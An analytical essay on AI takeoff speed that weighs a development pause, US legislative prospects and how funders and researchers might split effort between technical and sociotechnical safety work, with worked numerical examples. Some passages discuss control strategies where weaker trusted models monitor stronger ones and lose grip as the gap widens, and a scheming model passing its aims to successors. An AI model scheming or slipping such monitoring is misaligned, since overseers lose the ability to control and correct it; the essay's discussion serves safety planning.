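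Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An oral promise gives neither side a way to check the other's compliance, but an incident channel could later carry reports of suspected violations, and shared testing methods could help the two sides agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

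### Spare computing power

Some opponents of a pause worry that it would make the eventual takeoff faster. While nobody trained stronger models, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. When the pause ended, companies could use all the new chips and methods at once, and capabilities might jump.

Gan's assumptions about computing let us estimate the size of this effect. The table shows how long takeoff would last if companies paused at its start and then went back to spending half of their computing on stronger models. It also shows the share of computing that would keep takeoff at 18 months.

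| Length of pause | Length of takeoff afterwards | Share that keeps takeoff at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 14 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 11 months | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 3% |

The worry is justified if a pause ends without any limits. After a two-year pause, institutions would have about 6 months instead of 18 to learn from the newest systems. They would still benefit if they could do most of their preparation during the pause, because they would have 30 months before the end of takeoff instead of 18.

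Limits on the restart would solve the problem, but companies would have to keep a growing amount of computing out of research that their rivals might still be doing. Another solution is to stop the computing from building up. The national moratorium on data centres that Sanders wants would do this, but it would also hold back uses of AI unrelated to takeoff. The table probably overstates the effect, because Gan assumes that computing grows at the same rate whatever companies do. Companies that could not train stronger models would probably earn less and buy fewer chips.

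### What Washington might accept

Any limit on American companies would need the US government's cooperation, and President Trump opposes such limits. According to VOA, he said at a summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States rejected "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said it had some bad elements and that people had to be careful.

Congress may be more willing. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he expects to be very hard at today's level of concern. Voters are more concerned about AI than their politicians are. In polling Wiblin cites, 67% of Americans say AI is advancing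 too quickly and 2% say too slowly, and about four in five want safety rules even if they slow development.

Public concern about harms other than AI takeover could also slow a takeoff. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes how anger about many harms could unite people against AI companies, make it politically risky for governments to support them and lead to stricter rules. It also describes a government that recognises the risk to human survival and seeks a treaty with China. The first route needs much less agreement about superintelligence, but the resulting rules might slow chatbots and data centres without affecting research inside companies.

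Wiblin also lists measures that might win enough Republican votes to survive a veto. One would require companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. Legislators could support it to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, without accepting any of Christiano's estimates. Companies would have to stop training stronger models until they met the standard, so the law would impose part of the slowdown he wants and make a later pause safer.

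## How should safety effort be divided when takeoff speed is unknown?

A funder could spend ten million dollars on a campaign for a law requiring AI companies to guard their models against theft, or on research into catching models that deceive their developers. She has to choose before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be. A researcher choosing between a policy job and an interpretability job has the same problem.

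Both choices depend on how likely each takeoff speed is and on what extra work would achieve at that speed. The value of that work depends on how many other people are working on the problem and whether the work produces results in time.

Most writing on this subject is about when powerful AI will arrive, not how fast it will improve afterwards, but the two are probably related. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI arrives later. First, AI will probably automate the fastest routes to better AI, such as software research, before slower ones such as chip production. Second, if each improvement is hard to find, powerful AI will arrive later and take longer to get much better.

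### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should work on dangers that could destroy humanity's future but may be decades away. He argued that waiting has an advantage because the distant future is hard to foresee. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that it was the wrong kind, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. But changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does recruiting people who will recruit others. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much done early as done later, while recruitment or a change of direction could be worth ten times as much done early.

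When he wrote, experts' median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. A shorter horizon weakens both effects. A field that grows 10% a year becomes about eleven times as large in 25 years but only a third larger in three. Researchers who can study today's models also see the problem much more clearly than anyone did in 2014.

Ord thought money, political influence and committed supporters kept their value best, because people can use them against whatever danger emerges. By the same reasoning, trained officials and a well-staffed regulator are more likely to stay useful than a detailed rule about one kind of model.

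### Why unlikely cases can deserve more work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) accounted for how other people's work changes the value of one's own, which Ord had left out. He compared extra safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015 with extra work for a world where it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015.

He started from how little anyone knew about the difficulty of the problem. If it might take ten researcher-years or ten million, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success. An extra year of work therefore adds less when it joins a larger total. The value of extra work on a scenario is then proportional to

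chance of the scenario × relevance of today's work ÷ total work that the scenario will receive.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians. By those medians, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, and today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to later AI, because people can see near problems better. Later AI would receive ten times as much work in total, because people would have longer to do it. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work on later AI.

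His other model assumed that work done today attracts more work tomorrow. Under that assumption only the work already done matters, and by the median estimate later AI had received three times as much as early AI. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes extra work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on early AI. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. One colleague thought later AI would receive 1.4 times as much work as early AI, and another thought 30 times, so replacing one person's guesses with another's could reverse the answer.

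The same reasoning applies to takeoff speed, since a slow takeoff would give people more time to work and more warning signs. Suppose that a slow takeoff is 70% likely and would attract five times as much safety work as a fast one. If today's work is equally relevant to both, extra work aimed at a fast takeoff is worth about 2.1 times as much as extra work aimed at a slow one. A fast takeoff would remain the better target until its probability fell to about 17%.

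That is a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff, but it does not favour technical work in particular. Setting up a regulator that can order a shutdown within days would also prepare for one, unlike studying how AI slowly changes professional norms.

### An example with invented numbers

The table assigns a value to spending a little more money or time on each kind of work. The values are in invented units, one of which could stand for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe per million dollars.

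| Work | Value in a fast takeoff | Value in a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 3 | 2 |
| Sociotechnical, started when danger appears | 1 | 4 |
| Sociotechnical, prepared in advance | 2.5 | 4 |

Let *q* be the chance of a fast takeoff. The expected value of technical work is 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. The expected value of sociotechnical work that starts only when danger appears is 4 − 3*q*. The two values are equal when *q* is 50%. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 40% likely should therefore spend the next unit of effort on sociotechnical work, and someone who thinks it is 60% likely should spend it on technical work.

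Preparation changes the answer a good deal. Measures that people can arrange before a takeoff, such as audit access, standing authority and pre-set triggers, have an expected value of 4 − 1.5*q*. Technical work is better than these measures only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 80%.

The value of 2.5 assumes that people finish preparing before takeoff starts. A legislature would have more than a decade to prepare for a fast takeoff that starts in 2040, but almost no time for one that starts next year. If there is a 40% chance that a fast takeoff would begin before the measures are ready, and they are worth only 1 in that case, their expected value in a fast takeoff falls to 1.9 and the threshold falls to about 65%. So a funder needs to estimate when takeoff will start as well as how fast it will be.

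These thresholds apply only to the next unit. A funder who controls much of a field's money lowers the value of later units by spending the earlier ones. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, the best share for each kind of work is its expected value divided by the sum of the two expected values. At even odds, technical work and unprepared sociotechnical work each have an expected value of 2.5, so each should get half. Preparation raises the expected value of sociotechnical work to 3.25, which lowers the best technical share to about 43%.

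| Chance of a fast takeoff | Best technical share without preparation | Best technical share with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 39% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 80% | 64% | 50% |
| 100% | 75% | 55% |

Takeoff speed matters much less for these shares than for a single grant. Even someone certain of a fast takeoff should spend a quarter of the money on sociotechnical work if it is unprepared, or 45% if it is prepared.

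Part of this moderation comes from assuming logarithmic returns, which make the first dollar spent on anything almost infinitely valuable, so the model can never recommend dropping one kind of work. Cotton-Barratt warned that the results of his models depended quite a bit on this assumption. If returns follow the square root of spending instead, they diminish more slowly, and the best technical share with preparation is about 37% at even odds. Across all possible odds, it ranges from 20% to 59%, compared with 33% to 55% in the table.

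In this example, at even odds and without preparation, either kind of work has an expected value of 2.5. Knowing the takeoff speed would raise that to 3.5, because a funder could choose technical work in a fast takeoff and sociotechnical work in a slow one. With preparation, knowing the speed raises the expected value only from 3.25 to 3.5. Preparing in advance therefore reduces the need to forecast takeoff speed, which is useful because nobody can forecast it well.

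### How the field divides its people

Estimates of the actual split are rough. A 2025 count of organisations that work on AI safety found about 600 full-time staff doing technical work and 500 doing non-technical work, such as governance, advocacy and forecasting. The same person estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. By these estimates, the technical share fell from 75% to about 55%.

In the example, the best technical share is 55% if a fast takeoff is about 60% likely and nobody prepares, or if a fast takeoff is certain and people do prepare. The match with the field's split means little because the example's numbers are invented, but a funder with better estimates could use the same method to find which assumptions would make the field's split the best one.

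The count probably misses many people. Researchers pointed out that much safety work takes place in universities and companies that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and that several Chinese groups were absent. The count also includes some people it shouldn't. Someone at a university centre listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on governing very advanced AI. The most important number for the example is how many of the 500 were preparing measures that would work in a fast takeoff, and the count doesn't include it.

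It covers staff, not spending. Technical work probably has a larger share of spending than of staff, because experiments add computing costs to salaries.

### A fast takeoff hurts technical work too

In the example, technical work is more valuable in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. This could be right, since fewer people would have time to solve the problem and each contribution might matter more. But a fast takeoff would also leave less time for technical research.

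One reason is what Ord calls serial depth. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, and some research is similar because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If a safety method needs eight steps of three months each, it may still take two years with ten times as many researchers. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others he described, and the examples he knew from business suggested a delay of a couple of years at most. That was a small concern when he expected to have decades, but it is longer than the whole takeoff in the AI Futures Project's estimate.

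Another reason is that a faster takeoff would make strong models harder to control. According to Forethought, the most viable control strategies use weaker, trusted models to monitor the stronger model, help train it, strengthen the systems it might attack and contribute to alignment research. These checks get worse as the gap between the two models grows. If the trusted model is six months behind, the stronger model is about 2.8 times as capable when capability doubles every four months, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month.

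In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that AI may speed up programming and capabilities research more than alignment or governance research. People would then reach each level of capability with worse safeguards than they would have had at a slower pace. He adds that a scheming model could pass on its aims while helping to design its successor, so one failure could affect every later model.

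Technical work still has the advantage of not needing a legislature, and copies of a trustworthy AI could do safety research around the clock. So a fast takeoff may well harm technical work less than it harms new statutes. How much less is a matter of judgement, and the example's result depends on it. If technical work is worth 1.5 in a fast takeoff instead of 3, unprepared sociotechnical work is the better choice as long as the chance of a fast takeoff is below 80%, and prepared sociotechnical work is better than technical work whatever the chance.

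A reader who commented on one of Ord's later essays took this further, arguing that researchers are less likely to solve alignment if time is short, so alignment work becomes less attractive and efforts to gain time become more so. The reader thought there was relatively too much alignment research and not enough work on slowing AI down. The reader also criticised research on other problems, having seen almost no reports that asked how anyone would solve those problems if AI arrived soon. This criticism applies to much sociotechnical work. A researcher could answer it by explaining which decision the work would improve and who could still make that decision during a fast takeoff.

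### When each kind of work needs the other

The example adds up the values of technical and sociotechnical work as if they were independent, but each often depends on the other. OpenAI's monitoring methods didn't help in the July hacking tests because nobody had required staff to use them there. A law against deceptive models would be useless if inspectors had no test for deception. If each kind of work achieves nothing without the other, a funder should spend on whichever is further behind, whatever the odds of a fast takeoff.

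The dependence also holds at a larger scale, because people cannot leave every other problem to aligned AI, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Forethought's note multiplies the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by the value of the future if it is avoided. Suppose the chance is 60% and the value is 50 out of 100, giving 30. Raising the chance by ten percentage points adds 5, and raising the value by ten points adds 6. If a fast takeoff cuts the chance to 30%, the same increase in the chance still adds 5, but the same increase in the value adds only 3, because that future is less likely to happen. This supports moving effort towards preventing takeover.

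But a fast takeoff might also make a few people extremely powerful, which would lower the value of the future. If that value falls to 25, raising the chance of avoiding takeover by ten percentage points adds 2.5 to expected value, while raising the value of the future by ten points adds 3, so the case for concentrating on takeover disappears. Work on takeover also doesn't have to be technical, since security rules and outside audits reduce that risk too.

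The odds of a fast takeoff may depend on the work, since some sociotechnical work could slow takeoff. If a slow takeoff is worth 100 units more than a fast one, and each unit of unprepared sociotechnical work lowers the chance of a fast takeoff by one percentage point, this effect adds one unit to the work's value and raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. Technical work could have the opposite effect. A better way of training models to follow instructions makes them safer, but it also makes them more useful, and higher sales could fund a faster takeoff.

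### Hedging and concentrating

One can hedge by spreading effort over several scenarios, so that some of it is useful whatever happens, or concentrate by working only on the scenario where one's effort makes the most difference.

Whether to split effort or concentrate it depends partly on the size of the budget. A large funder should usually hedge because returns diminish. A small donor who wants to do the most good in expectation should give everything to the area that is underfunded relative to the ideal split. If the ideal technical share is 43% and the current share is 55%, she should give only to sociotechnical work, because her donation is too small to close the gap. A researcher is in much the same position, since half a career in each field may achieve less than a full career in one.

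In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that experts disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that nobody should plan around one date. His own median is 2038, with an 80% chance that it happens between three and 100 years from now. He thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for AI that transforms the world soon, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little work whose benefits would come late. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, many of whom governments want to hire.

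Ord thinks people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should carry on with that, rather than each person hedging. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said a European or international alternative to an American AI project would be pointless if powerful AI were two years away but might be the most important thing to build if it were ten years away.

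A reply to Ord's essay argues for concentrating on scenarios where AI arrives early. Its writer gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The writer argues that people can plan better for a world that resembles today's, that AI is more dangerous if it arrives soon, and that more people will work on the later scenarios anyway. The writer also expects work done for an early arrival to stay useful if AI comes late, and thinks the reverse is less often true.

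That last claim is doubtful for some technical work, since methods designed for today's models may not suit a different kind of AI in 2038. It is more plausible for security rules, whistleblower protection and emergency powers, which would still be useful in a slow takeoff.

Ord and his critic disagree about timelines, but this affects only some choices between projects. Ord thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps 80% of its value, and has to be only 1.25 times as good as one that produces results immediately. At the critic's odds, it would have to be twice as good. (The critic's estimate concerns an earlier milestone, the automation of AI research, so the true gap may be smaller.) The disagreement matters only for slower projects that are between 1.25 and two times as good. A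 project with ten times the impact is worth choosing on either estimate, unless work on early AI matters so much more that it outweighs the difference.

Forethought advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once to lean towards scenarios in which AI automates its own research by the end of 2027. It advises funders to lean towards 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. It advises people who want to improve the future that follows, for example by preventing coups, to look ten years ahead or more. This advice rests partly on two researchers' guesses about how good the future would be in each case if people avoided a takeover. One guessed it would be 29% better with AI in 2035 than in 2027, and the other guessed 54%. They admit that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

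Emotion can distort these choices in either direction. Cotton-Barratt observed that people hate looking silly, and that someone who spends twenty years preparing for an early danger will probably see it fail to appear. A regulator who drills for a fast takeoff that never comes may feel silly too. In the interview, Ord describes the opposite worry, that someone who takes on a long project may feel like a "chump" if AI makes years of work obsolete. Either choice could still have been right, given what the person knew at the time.
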